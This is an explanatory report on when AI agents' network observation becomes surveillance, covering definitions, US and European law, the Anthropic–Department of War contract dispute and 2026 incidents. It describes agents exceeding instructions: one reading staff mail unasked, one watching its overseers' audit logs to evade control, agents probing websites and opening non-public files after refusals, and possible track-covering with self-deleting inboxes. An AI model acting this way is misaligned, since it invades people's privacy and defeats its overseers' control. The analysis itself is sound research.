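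- π_U is the user's request, and π_S is the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. π_S* is a surveillance instruction, and ⊕ means that someone has inserted it into the system prompt.
- The sign ~ indicates that chance plays a part, since an agent may act differently each time it receives the same request.
- a* ⊨ Exf means that action a* sends content from the session to a recipient outside the trust boundary of the user's task. "Exf" is short for exfiltration, and ∃ means that τ* contains at least one such action.
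- Pr is the probability of this happening.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise a folder, and in 4 of 100 runs the assistant also e-mails its findings to the compliance office. The estimated probability is 0.04, so the assistant meets the first condition for any δ up to that value. For the second condition, ε has to allow for slight differences between two honest summaries of the same folder. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, summaries from runs in which the agent e-mailed reports scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points lower out of 100.

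The definition deliberately includes justified reports. An assistant that finds evidence of a company hiding battery fires and tells the safety regulator may meet both conditions, as may one that tells a manager about a job search. Jeong and colleagues rely on contextual integrity to distinguish the two cases. Under that theory, reporting a serious crime may be appropriate, but the monitoring that came before the report may still break a norm.

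They also describe each case by what triggers the report and by its objective. An agent may report on a schedule, after a particular event, or because it expects something to happen. The objective is either "protective" or "monitoring", and by "monitoring" they mean observation in the interest of an individual or organisation. This is nearly the opposite of the usual contrast between monitoring and surveillance, in which monitoring is the more innocent word.

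The formula compares an agent's behaviour with and without a surveillance instruction, so it does not cover an agent that reports on its user without one, as several models did in the same experiments. It also requires the agent to send something, which excludes the agent in variant D because it reads the audit logs and tells nobody. The formula also excludes the agent in variant B, because its reports go to the analysts who use it. Variant C meets the definition if the trust boundary of the analysts' task excludes the managers, because the managers receive names while the analysts' alerts stay the same. The people on the list in variant C are not the agent's users, so the formula is wider than the usual description of agentic surveillance as reporting on a user.

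### Seven questions about an observing agent

Between them, these definitions suggest seven questions to ask about any agent that observes a network.

- Target: does the agent attend to people or to systems, and to particular people or to everyone? Lyon requires personal details, and Clarke separates the identified suspect from the group.
- Purpose: what does the operator want to do with the results? Lyon's definition depends on this more than on anything else.
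- Notice: what do the observed parties know? The IETF makes their ignorance a condition of wiretapping. Clarke warns that people often cannot tell from a notice what it means for them.
- Scope: how much does the agent read, and does it read content? Farrell and Tschofenig stress scale and intrusiveness, and Nissenbaum the kind of information.
- Retention: how long do the agent and its operator keep the data? None of the definitions makes this a condition. But the IETF treats a later search of stored records like a live tap, and Clarke argues that people are more likely to misread data outside its original context.
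- Recipient: who receives the results? This matters most to Nissenbaum and to Jeong and colleagues.
- Contest: can the observed parties find out about a result and challenge it? Clarke cites a New York State programme that compared records from different sources, in which timing problems alone made half the matches false.

Target and purpose largely determine whether the word "surveillance" applies, because surveillance means attention to people in order to influence, manage or control them. Who receives the data is often the best evidence of purpose, since it is hard to explain why network security would require sending names to personnel managers. The other questions, about scope, notice, retention and the chance to contest, show how much justification the operator owes.

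The hospital example needs further assumptions before the questions fully apply. Suppose the hospital keeps connection records and flagged messages for 90 days, and the agent discards other messages as soon as it reads them. In variants A and B, the analysts ask an employee for an explanation before acting on an alert. In variant C, the managers keep their lists indefinitely.

| Question | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C | Variant D |
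|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Devices, and indirectly their users | All staff and the people who write to them | All staff, to single out those who may leave | The audit group's checks on the agent |
| Purpose | Finding intrusions | Finding fraud and stolen passwords | Telling managers who may leave | Unknown |
| Notice | General sentence in the handbook | The same sentence | Nothing about the lists | None |
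| Scope | Connection records | Full text of messages | Full text of messages | The audit group's logs |
| Retention | 90 days | 90 days for flagged messages | Lists kept with no time limit | Unknown |
| Recipient | Security analysts | Security analysts | Managers | None |
| Contest | Staff can explain before analysts act | Staff can explain before analysts act | No chance, as staff do not know of the lists | No chance, as the audit group does not know |

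Variant A is monitoring because it has a stated purpose and an identifiable authority, and the agent focuses on devices. Keeping the records longer could change this assessment, because five years of connection records would show when each person worked and which services they used.

Variant B is also monitoring, but Clarke would call it surveillance too, since the agent systematically examines what people communicate. The narrower of Lyon's two wordings might not cover it, because the hospital wants to stop fraud rather than manage staff. Whichever label applies, the hospital has more to justify than in variant A. A nurse who reads in the handbook that the hospital monitors its network for security might not expect software to read her chats with a colleague. Patients and suppliers who e-mail the hospital have probably never seen the handbook. The hospital could fix part of the problem by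 telling staff what the agent reads and limiting it to messages with links, attachments or payment requests.

Variant C is surveillance under any of these definitions that depends on purpose or recipient, even though the audit group knows about the instruction. Mistakes are also likely to go uncorrected. If a nurse helps her brother with his CV and the agent lists her as a job-seeker, her managers may pass her over for promotion, and she will not know there is an error to correct.

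Variant D fits neither term well. It is not proper monitoring, because nobody authorised the agent to read the audit logs for a set purpose. But surveillance requires an aim, and the agent may just have opened the logs during a broad search for error messages. If it then used them to learn when the audit group was not checking, and acted at those times, "surveillance" would be a fair description, because the agent would be watching its overseers to evade their control. The questions about notice and contest mostly protect people weaker than the observer. In variant D, the overseers have the right to switch the agent off but do not know they have a reason to consider it.

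### Secrecy and surveillance

Surveillance can be done openly. Lyon points out that one role of London's Metropolitan Police, founded in 1829, was to prevent crime by patrolling visibly. The hospital in variant C could announce at a staff meeting that an agent reads all messages and gives managers a weekly list of likely leavers. The agent's reading would no longer be covert, but managers would still be watching staff to manage them. The announcement might even increase the managers' control, since employees would stop mentioning interviews and perhaps stop trusting the chat.

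Clarke writes that personal surveillance at its most secret can deny people natural justice, because they cannot answer what they do not know about. At its most open, it can amount to coercion or blackmail. Telling people they are being watched can therefore remove the first wrong but introduce the second.

Secrecy does not make an observation surveillance either. The staff in variant A do not know that an AI agent reads the connection records, but its purpose is still to find intruders. In variant D, the audit group knows nothing at all, and whether the agent is conducting surveillance depends on an aim that nobody has established. Wiretapping, as the IETF defines it, does require secrecy. If the hospital told everyone concerned that messages were being read in variant B, the reading could not be wiretapping, although it might still be surveillance.

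### When the purpose changes

The hospital has to change only the purpose and the recipient to turn variant B into variant C. Clarke describes a similar step in police work. An officer stops a driver for a traffic offence and uses the stop to check whether the car is stolen and whether there is a warrant for the driver's arrest. The offence justifies the stop, but the justification for the further checks is less clear. An agent that comes across a job offer while looking for fraudulent links is in much the same position.

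The IETF considered such changes likely because, in its experience, people tend to use a tool for any purpose it serves well, whatever its designers intended. Clarke notes that international conventions forbid using data for a new purpose without consent or legal authority. But he doubts that consent offers much protection, because people may not understand the wording or may be in no position to refuse. An employee whose contract depends on accepting a monitoring policy, for example, cannot easily refuse.

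A change of purpose can also turn surveillance into monitoring. Suppose the hospital tells the agent to stop listing likely leavers and to count how many messages on each ward mention exhaustion after night shifts. If the agent reports only totals and the hospital uses them to plan staffing, the target is the rota. This works only if the wards are large enough, because on a ward with a single night nurse, the managers could easily guess who wrote the messages. The managers can also still use their old lists until someone deletes them.

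An agent's purpose is hard to check from outside. The agents in variants B and C read the same messages, so their activity at the vantage point would look almost identical. An auditor can more easily check what an agent is allowed to do, where its reports go and which files it keeps. If an agent that is supposed to look only for fraud can also send messages to the personnel department, the auditor has good reason to ask why.

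### Is it surveillance if no person looks?

In variants A, B and C, the agent reads far more than any person does. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted by the sociologist Kieran Healy). He was writing about electronic surveillance of US citizens by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Computers first search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that may be of interest. Posner reasoned that this search does not invade privacy because a computer is not sentient, and that it even protects privacy because it keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

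Posner acknowledged a limit in a restatement that Young (2006) reproduces. He wrote that an officer who wanted to examine a conversation the program had picked out would be constrained by the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The legal safeguard therefore applies when the machine passes something to a person. Posner later went much further than his argument about machines requires. The Intercept (2014) reports that he told a conference that the NSA should have "carte blanche" to collect what it wants, and that privacy is "overvalued".

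Whether machine reading protects privacy depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the agent in variant B flags one message in a hundred. The analysts then read 1,000 messages a day and leave the other 99,000 unread. This is much more private than having 35 people read everything, but few hospitals would hire 35 people to do that. Without the agent, the analysts would probably read only the suspicious messages that staff forwarded to them, so the agent would increase the number of private messages that strangers read. Clarke observed the same effect in 1988. Once organisations could delegate watching to what he called "a reliable, ever-wakeful servant", watching became cheaper, and more organisations monitored more people.

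Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself*, grants that computers are not sentient but objects that Posner overlooks officials' tendency to put everyone under surveillance simply because they can. Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, criticises the related official view that the government has not "collected" electronic data until it has processed the data into intelligible form. James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, compared the NSA's store of data to a library in which very few books are ever read. Schneier replies that, by the official reasoning, if a friend has thousands of books at home, the unread ones would not count as a collection.

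Several of the definitions already allow the observer to be a machine. The IETF says that a party to a wiretap can be "equipment acting on behalf of persons", so delivering information to an agent can count as wiretapping. Lyon writes that surveillance can make people visible without an operator deliberately paying attention to them.

Posner's argument is strongest for a machine that reads a message, finds nothing, keeps nothing and does nothing. A spam filter is close to this. It is hard to say what the sender has lost, unless knowing that software reads the mail makes people more guarded. An AI agent may differ because it can understand, remember and act on what it reads.

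Posner's computers looked for names and numbers and passed on the conversations that contained them. An agent can pass on a conclusion instead. When a manager in variant C reads that a pharmacist is looking for another job, he learns what her messages revealed without opening any of them. Posner could answer that the invasion happens when the manager reads the list. That seems right, but any safeguard must then cover the agent's conclusions as well as the original messages. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, argues that an observer's intelligence does not determine whether there is an invasion of privacy, but that a more intelligent observer, human or machine, extracts more and subtler information. The second point matters more now that software can recognise a job search from an oblique remark.

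An agent's memory weakens the argument further. A filter that discards every message it does not flag leaves no record of those messages for a person to read later. But if an agent stores summaries of all messages, a manager can ask it next year who complained about the new rota, even if nobody cared about that when the agent read them. Clarke quotes US congressman Frank Horton, who said in the 1960s that one of the most practical safeguards of privacy was that personal records were scattered across many places. An agent with a long memory and access to several systems removes much of that safeguard, even before anyone asks it a question.

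The argument is weakest when the agent itself acts. Posner's safeguard depends on an officer wanting to look at what the machine has found. Suppose the hospital changes variant C so that the agent sends no list to anyone and instead gives fewer training places to employees who seem likely to leave. A manager would not know why a particular nurse had not received a place. No person has read a message or a name, so on Posner's account nobody's privacy has suffered, and his safeguard never applies. Yet the hospital is managing its staff on the basis of their private conversations, which is surveillance by either of Lyon's wordings.

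## When does the law allow monitoring that is not disclosed?

US federal law allows an organisation to read much of the traffic on its own network without telling users, as long as it is protecting the network or one party to each communication has agreed. In Europe, an organisation must normally tell people that it observes them, and needs a strong reason not to. Most of these rules are older than AI agents and assume that a person decides what to read, so they are a poor fit for an agent that decides for itself.

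### The US Wiretap Act

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to electronic communications in 1986. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a communication, which means using a device to acquire its contents. "Contents" covers any information about the communication's substance or meaning. Victims can also sue, and a court may award each $10,000 or more without proof of loss.

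The Act allows anyone not acting for the government to intercept a communication if one party has consented beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. If a nurse consents to monitoring of her e-mail, for example, her consent covers the messages patients send her, even if the patients don't know about it. But consent to one kind of monitoring does not cover every other kind. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a company had told its sales staff that it would monitor their sales calls. A supervisor then listened as an employee told a friend about an interview for another job. The appeals court held that she had not consented to this, and that the company's curiosity about her plans did not make listening part of its ordinary business.

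A second exception lets people who work for the provider of a communication service intercept messages if this is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. An employer that runs its own e-mail system can usually rely on this exception. A similar exception covers interception in the ordinary course of a provider's business. In 2013, Judge Lucy Koh considered whether it allowed Google's software to scan Gmail messages to select advertisements. She refused to dismiss the case, although no person had read the messages. In her view, the exception covered interception that helped Google deliver e-mail, but not everything that earned it money.

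The exception for computer trespassers, which Congress added in 2001, is narrow. It lets the police, or someone working with them, intercept an intruder's communications on a computer whose owner has agreed. The interception must be part of a lawful investigation and must not pick up anyone else's communications. A hospital acting alone cannot use this exception, and the police could not use it for an agent that reads everybody's messages to find the intruder's.

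Where the agent reads a message also matters, because several appeals courts have held that interception occurs only while a message is in transit. Stored messages fall under another law, the Stored Communications Act, which exempts the provider of the service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurer searched its own server for the e-mails of a man who sold its policies, and the court found no violation of either law. An agent that copies an e-mail from the network may therefore need an exception that it would not need if it read the same e-mail on the server a second later.

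### A temporary law on security monitoring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives network owners much broader permission. It defines "monitor" as "to acquire, identify, or scan, or to possess" information stored on, processed by or passing through an information system. This definition covers message content as well as connection records, and it includes monitoring of both people and devices.

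A private organisation may monitor its own systems, or another organisation's with written consent, to protect those systems or the information on them from a security threat or weakness. It may do so despite any other law, including the Wiretap Act, and courts must dismiss lawsuits over monitoring that complies. The organisation does not have to tell its users. An agent could therefore lawfully read all staff messages for signs of intrusion without the staff being told, but the monitoring would lose this protection if the agent read them for another purpose.

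The Act was still in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress first passed it for ten years, to 30 September 2025, and it has lapsed twice since then, according to Bureaucracy Times's *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, define AI in it, and address AI that organisations use strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate has not done the same. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

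If the Act lapses again, monitoring done before the lapse stays protected. An organisation would have to rely on the exceptions in the Wiretap Act for anything its agent read afterwards, and these are an awkward basis for an agent that runs all the time.

### Notice to employees in New York

Some states also require employers to tell employees about monitoring. Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor telephone calls, e-mail or internet use have had to give new employees written notice, obtain an acknowledgement and display the notice where staff can see it. The state's attorney general can impose a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

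The notice only has to tell employees that the employer may monitor their communications at any time and by any lawful means. It need not mention an AI agent, what the agent looks for or who receives the results, so the managers in variant C could comply and still keep their list of job-seekers secret. New York also exempts processes that manage the type or volume of e-mail or internet use, provided they do not target a particular individual and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A spam filter easily qualifies and variant A probably does too, but variant C does not.

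### Covert surveillance in UK law

Under section 26 of the UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, surveillance is covert "if, and only if" it is done in a way "calculated to ensure" that the people concerned are unaware that it "is or may be taking place". This definition is narrower than that of Jeong and colleagues because it excludes cases where an organisation simply forgets to tell people. Because of the words "or may be", surveillance might also not be covert if people have been given a general warning.

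The definition matters mainly to public authorities such as the police, which can obtain authorisation for covert surveillance in a specific investigation. In 2006, the tribunal that hears complaints about such surveillance decided that the scheme does not cover what a public authority does as an ordinary employer, so other rules apply when a hospital observes its staff. Regulations from 2018 allow an organisation to intercept messages on its own system for purposes such as detecting unauthorised use, if it has made all reasonable efforts to inform the system's users. In its 2023 guidance, the UK's data protection regulator accepts covert monitoring of workers only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, and expects senior management to authorise it.

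### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have respected the European Convention on Human Rights, including the right to private life and correspondence in Article 8. Its judgments bind states, so they affect private employers through national courts.

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a Romanian engineer whose employer had asked him to open a messaging account to answer customers. The employer recorded the account for about a week in 2007, collected private messages to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for breaking a ban on personal use. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Court found by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect him. It told national courts to consider six matters:

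- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, including of the nature of the monitoring;
- how far the monitoring went, and whether it covered only the flow of communications or also their content;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which have to be weightier for content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what the consequences were for the employee;
- whether there were safeguards, in particular against reading content without prior warning.

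The Court has, however, allowed monitoring without notice. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager who had found losses of more than €80,000 over five months installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the tills. He dismissed employees whom the hidden cameras had filmed stealing. The Court accepted this by fourteen votes to three, because he had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the losses were large, and he had filmed for only ten days in an area open to the public. It added that the slightest suspicion of theft would not justify hidden cameras, and that only an overriding need to protect significant interests could excuse the lack of notice. The ruling therefore gives little support to an agent that reads everyone's messages all year in case one of them reveals something.

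*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned the bulk interception of communications by British intelligence. The Court described a process that interferes more with private life at each stage. The service collects and briefly stores communications, applies search terms to them, has analysts examine the results, and finally keeps or shares what it has found. Article 8 applies from the first stage, although collecting data and discarding it at once is not a particularly serious interference. The need for safeguards is greatest towards the end. The Court found a violation, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception and because the service could search for identifiable people without prior internal approval.

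This is a more useful account of machine reading than Posner's, because it does not depend entirely on whether a person looks. But the judges had search terms and human analysts in mind. An AI agent searches and examines in one step, because it has to interpret a message to decide whether the message matters. If a court treated that step as mere filtering, the agent could draw conclusions about everyone under the light safeguards that apply to an early stage. It would make more sense to determine the stage by what the agent extracts and keeps.

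### Duties to inform in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to process personal data transparently. Under Article 13, an organisation that collects data from a person must tell that person at the time who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. It must also tell the person before using the data for another purpose. Article 14 covers data obtained from other sources. It usually gives the organisation up to a month to notify the person, and it requires no notice where giving it would seriously impair the aim of the processing. Article 13 has no such exception, so an organisation that wants to collect data from a person without telling them would need a specific exemption in national or EU law.

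It therefore matters which article applies to an observing agent. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that Article 13 covers data an organisation gathers by observing people, including through network equipment. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2025, in a case about ticket inspectors with body cameras in Stockholm. It was concerned that applying Article 14 would permit hidden surveillance. By this reasoning, the hospital would have to inform its staff before the agent read their messages. It is less clear which article applies to the patients and suppliers who write to the staff, since the hospital doesn't choose them and doesn't always know who they are.

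The EU's AI Act will also require employers to inform the workers concerned and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. The agent in variant C would probably be one, because it profiles individuals for their managers, while a tool that looks only for fraudulent links might not be. An employer that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use can also take on the much heavier duties of a provider. The duty to inform was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the first group of high-risk duties, including this one, to 2 December 2027. Until then, workers have to rely on the GDPR and national employment law.

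### The hospital under two rules

To compare the two approaches, suppose first that the hospital is private and in the United States, and then that it is in a European country whose courts follow *Bărbulescu*. In both cases, the agent takes its data directly from the network.

| Variant | Wiretap Act | *Bărbulescu* criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A: connection records, to find intrusions | No interception, as the agent acquires no contents | Probably acceptable, though the notice should describe the monitoring |
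| B: full text of messages, to find fraud | Interception, but the provider exception probably covers it | Doubtful until staff know that the agent reads content |
| C: full text of messages, to list job-seekers | Probably unlawful interception | Almost certainly a violation |

Variant A raises few problems. A separate US statute restricts recording addresses and times without a court order, but it exempts providers protecting their own property or service. Variant A also raises few problems in Europe, because the agent records only the flow of communications and does so for a legitimate purpose.

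In variant B, the US hospital can argue that looking for fraudulent links and stolen passwords protects its property. The same purpose gives it a second defence while the 2015 Act remains in force. The European hospital has an equally good purpose, but the general sentence in its handbook does not give clear notice that an agent reads the content of messages. A court would also ask whether the agent could do its job by reading fewer messages.

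Variant C fails under both rules. A list of job-seekers does not protect the hospital's property, and *Watkins* suggests that agreeing to security monitoring does not mean agreeing to be monitored for job-hunting. The hospital could face $10 million in damages, at $10,000 for each of 1,000 employees. *López Ribalda* would not justify the European hospital's monitoring either, because looking for another job is not misconduct.

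The US result changes if the agent reads the same messages from the mail server after they arrive. The Wiretap Act would then probably not apply, and the provider's exemption for stored messages does not depend on purpose. The hospital might therefore have no federal liability under either statute for variant C, even though the pharmacist and her managers would be in the same position as before. The result under the European rule would not change.

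### When an agent exceeds its instructions

In the variants so far, the hospital told the agent what to read. Suppose instead that the agent in variant A, which should look only at connection records, notices an odd login. It finds that its account can also open staff mail while the mail is passing through the network, and without being asked, it reads the pharmacist's messages to look for an explanation.

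The Wiretap Act punishes only intentional interception, and US law does not recognise software as having intentions of its own. The nearest precedent may be the *Pharmatrak* litigation of 2003. Pharmatrak compared traffic on drug companies' websites and had assured its clients that it would not collect personal information, but its software collected some anyway. The appeals court explained that an interception by mistake is not intentional, and the trial court then ruled for Pharmatrak. The hospital could also argue that its agent intercepted messages by mistake, at least the first time. That argument would be much weaker if its analysts had seen the messages in a report and let the agent continue.

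In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose to avoid the problem by holding AI systems to objective standards of conduct and asking whether those who deploy them took reasonable care. Here, the question would be why an agent that needed only connection records had access to the mail. That seems a better question than what the hospital intended, because otherwise an operator that never checks its agent would have the best defence. But a court cannot simply read negligence into a statute that requires intention.

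Under the GDPR, processing can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to be. However, the Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a regulator may fine an organisation only if it acted intentionally or negligently, though its management need not have known. In a second case on the same day, the court held that an organisation can be responsible for what a contractor does with data on its behalf, unless the contractor acted in a way to which the organisation cannot reasonably have agreed. This exception concerns contractors, which are people or organisations that can themselves be liable, so a hospital could have difficulty applying it to an AI agent that went too far. If the law excused the hospital because of its software's behaviour, the pharmacist might have nobody to hold responsible.

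Consent raises a different problem, because a message has at least two parties. When Muse read a Signal message on a Meta employee's phone, the employee's sister, who was the other party, had not consented. Under the federal Wiretap Act, the employee's consent would be enough, if she gave it. Some states require more. California, for instance, generally requires the consent of all parties to a confidential communication. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called several companies' customer service lines complained that Google's AI software had listened in. Google argued that it was merely the companies' tool. A federal judge let the case proceed because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models and could therefore count as an outside listener. Other judges have asked whether the supplier actually uses the data for itself, and which test applies remains unsettled.

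Under Europe's GDPR, one person cannot consent for another. The law does not apply to someone who handles a friend's messages for purely personal reasons, but this exemption does not cover the company that runs the agent. That company needs its own legal basis for processing the friend's data, and it may need a different one for each use.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) intervened in November 2026 after X, Elon Musk's social network, began in late October to train its models on data about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected. This data includes information the agent finds online by itself. The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных* gives another example, holiday photographs that someone sends to a friend who uses an agent. Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners, told Politico that the DPC had expressed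 serious concern and asked X to suspend the processing, and that X had confirmed doing so. The DPC is also in talks with a second company, which it has not named.

Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* explains that a user who gives an agent content for a task does not automatically permit the company to train models on other people's personal data in it. But X suspended this training by accepting a request, not because of a ruling. Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* reports that X had also agreed to limits on its training data after the DPC went to court in 2024, and that in 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts. The new suspension covers only training. It does not settle whether Grok Bot may read the friend's photographs or whether anyone has to tell the people in them.

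Liability is unsettled too, because several companies often contribute to one agent. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny that they intended an interception, or that their part of the system caused it. The EU's new rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but do not allow claims for an invasion of privacy alone. The pharmacist would probably have to sue the hospital under the GDPR, and the hospital would then try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier under their contract.

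### The contract dispute over domestic surveillance

Contracts can forbid observation that the law allows. The best-known attempt to do this led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that let them analyse foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

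The disagreement over surveillance was about what the law already allows. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be innocuous, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. A contract for all lawful uses would therefore permit it. Anthropic also told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This would be a much larger case of an agent exceeding its instructions.

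OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows all lawful purposes, but a clause added on 2 March states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also rules out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with personal data the government has bought. This addresses Amodei's example directly, but "intentionally" and "deliberate" again raise the question of whose intention counts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what these words mean for Americans whose data turn up incidentally in a large collection. If an analyst asks an agent about a foreign suspect and the agent assembles files on the suspect's American relatives, the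 department could say that nobody intended to monitor them.

Someone must also be able to tell when a limit has been broken. The district court described Anthropic's terms as "a purely contractual limit", because the company could not enforce them technically and could not see directly how the department used Claude. OpenAI says its contract is stronger here because its models run only in the cloud, it operates the safeguards itself, and its staff with security clearance are involved. This gives OpenAI a chance to notice a breach, though its stated remedy is to end the contract. An American whose data an agent had analysed would not be a party to either company's agreement and would probably never learn of the breach. EFF, a US digital rights group, argues in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress should set the limits by statute instead of leaving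 them to private negotiations between the military and an AI company.

After Anthropic refused the department's terms, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August 2026, the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the designation under the first statute was illegal. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

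The rulings differ mainly because they rest on different statutes. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals judges did not dispute that the first statute requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The majority read the second statute as requiring only a reasonable concern that Claude might refuse to work when the military needed it. The dissenting judge thought both statutes require malicious intent. Neither court decided whether the surveillance Anthropic wanted to exclude would be lawful.

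For now, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

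## What have AI agents been found observing without permission?

In 2026, AI agents opened non-public files on Australian government websites, took private data from another AI company and weakened the monitoring that their own developer relied on. Most of the known incidents involve OpenAI. A dozen US states are suing the company over its safety measures, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Courts have hardly begun to decide who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions.

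News reports about these cases often merge passive observation with unauthorised access, concealment and intent, although each can occur without the others. Unauthorised access means getting into files or systems that the owner or operator has not opened to the agent. Concealment here means any step that hides something, even if the agent took it for another reason. An AI agent's intent is the aim indicated by its recorded reasoning or behaviour. For example, an agent can break into a server without hiding its traces. Nobody knows what the agent in variant D of the hospital example reads, although it doesn't break into anything.

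### Non-public files on Australian health websites

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent had the task of compiling public data on medical spending. When the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it access by one route, the agent tried another, The Indian Express reports. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, citing the Financial Times, adds that OpenAI's models opened both public and non-public files on Australian public health sites that month.

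The task covered only public data, so it didn't authorize the agent to open the other files. The agent also sent requests to the site and kept trying after a refusal, which goes beyond passive observation. The known facts fit an agent that was trying to finish its task, and they don't show it trying to hide these particular requests.

Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat a second attempt after a refusal as a red flag. That rule might have caught the Medicare case. But people also try another route when a web page won't load, so a system that flagged every second attempt, regardless of the reason for the refusal, would raise alarms constantly.

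The case became public in late September. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Transluce, an AI research group, had found similar behaviour elsewhere, with agents probing data providers for flaws during routine tasks.

### Data from 55 websites

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, then spent 48 hours searching publicly available data for more traces of OpenAI's agents. It found 55 websites from which agents had collected data between March and 20 September, including those of the FBI's crime data service and the Mayo Clinic (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Most of the collected data was public.

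In Asymmetric's fuller account, *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report that the agents seem to have started with research questions about health, trade and universities, possibly as part of an evaluation. When their restricted tools could not fetch an answer, the agents had public web services visit the sites for them. They reached several unreleased test versions of websites, and some of these returned data, though as far as Asymmetric knows this data was public. The agents also looked for configuration files that could reveal non-public information, and tried to make a US Department of Education database return more records than it should. Majid and colleagues found evidence of these attempts but no evidence that any succeeded.

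The figure of 55 therefore includes both a site that served an agent a public table and one where an agent searched for hidden files. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) describes the sites as "probed", while Smalley writes that agents accessed data from them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose site was among those Asymmetric named, said no private information had been accessed.

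Asymmetric was less certain about concealment. Agents opened private accounts on a website-scanning service, which kept their searches out of public view, and created temporary e-mail inboxes, one of them set to delete itself after 48 hours. Some records were erased or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. Pippa Thompson, one of Asymmetric's founders, said it was "possible" that the agents were deliberately covering their tracks, but the company could not tell whether the concealment was instead a side effect of the limits on their tools.

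Both explanations are plausible. An agent may need an account to use a scanning service, and an e-mail address to open that account, so a temporary inbox has an obvious use besides secrecy. The agents also left enough public scan reports for strangers to reconstruct much of their work in a weekend. This is only weak evidence that they weren't trying to hide, because investigators who rely on public records see only the activity that stayed public. Majid told the Financial Times that OpenAI has the main access to its agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Those records could show whether any agent chose a private account for its privacy.

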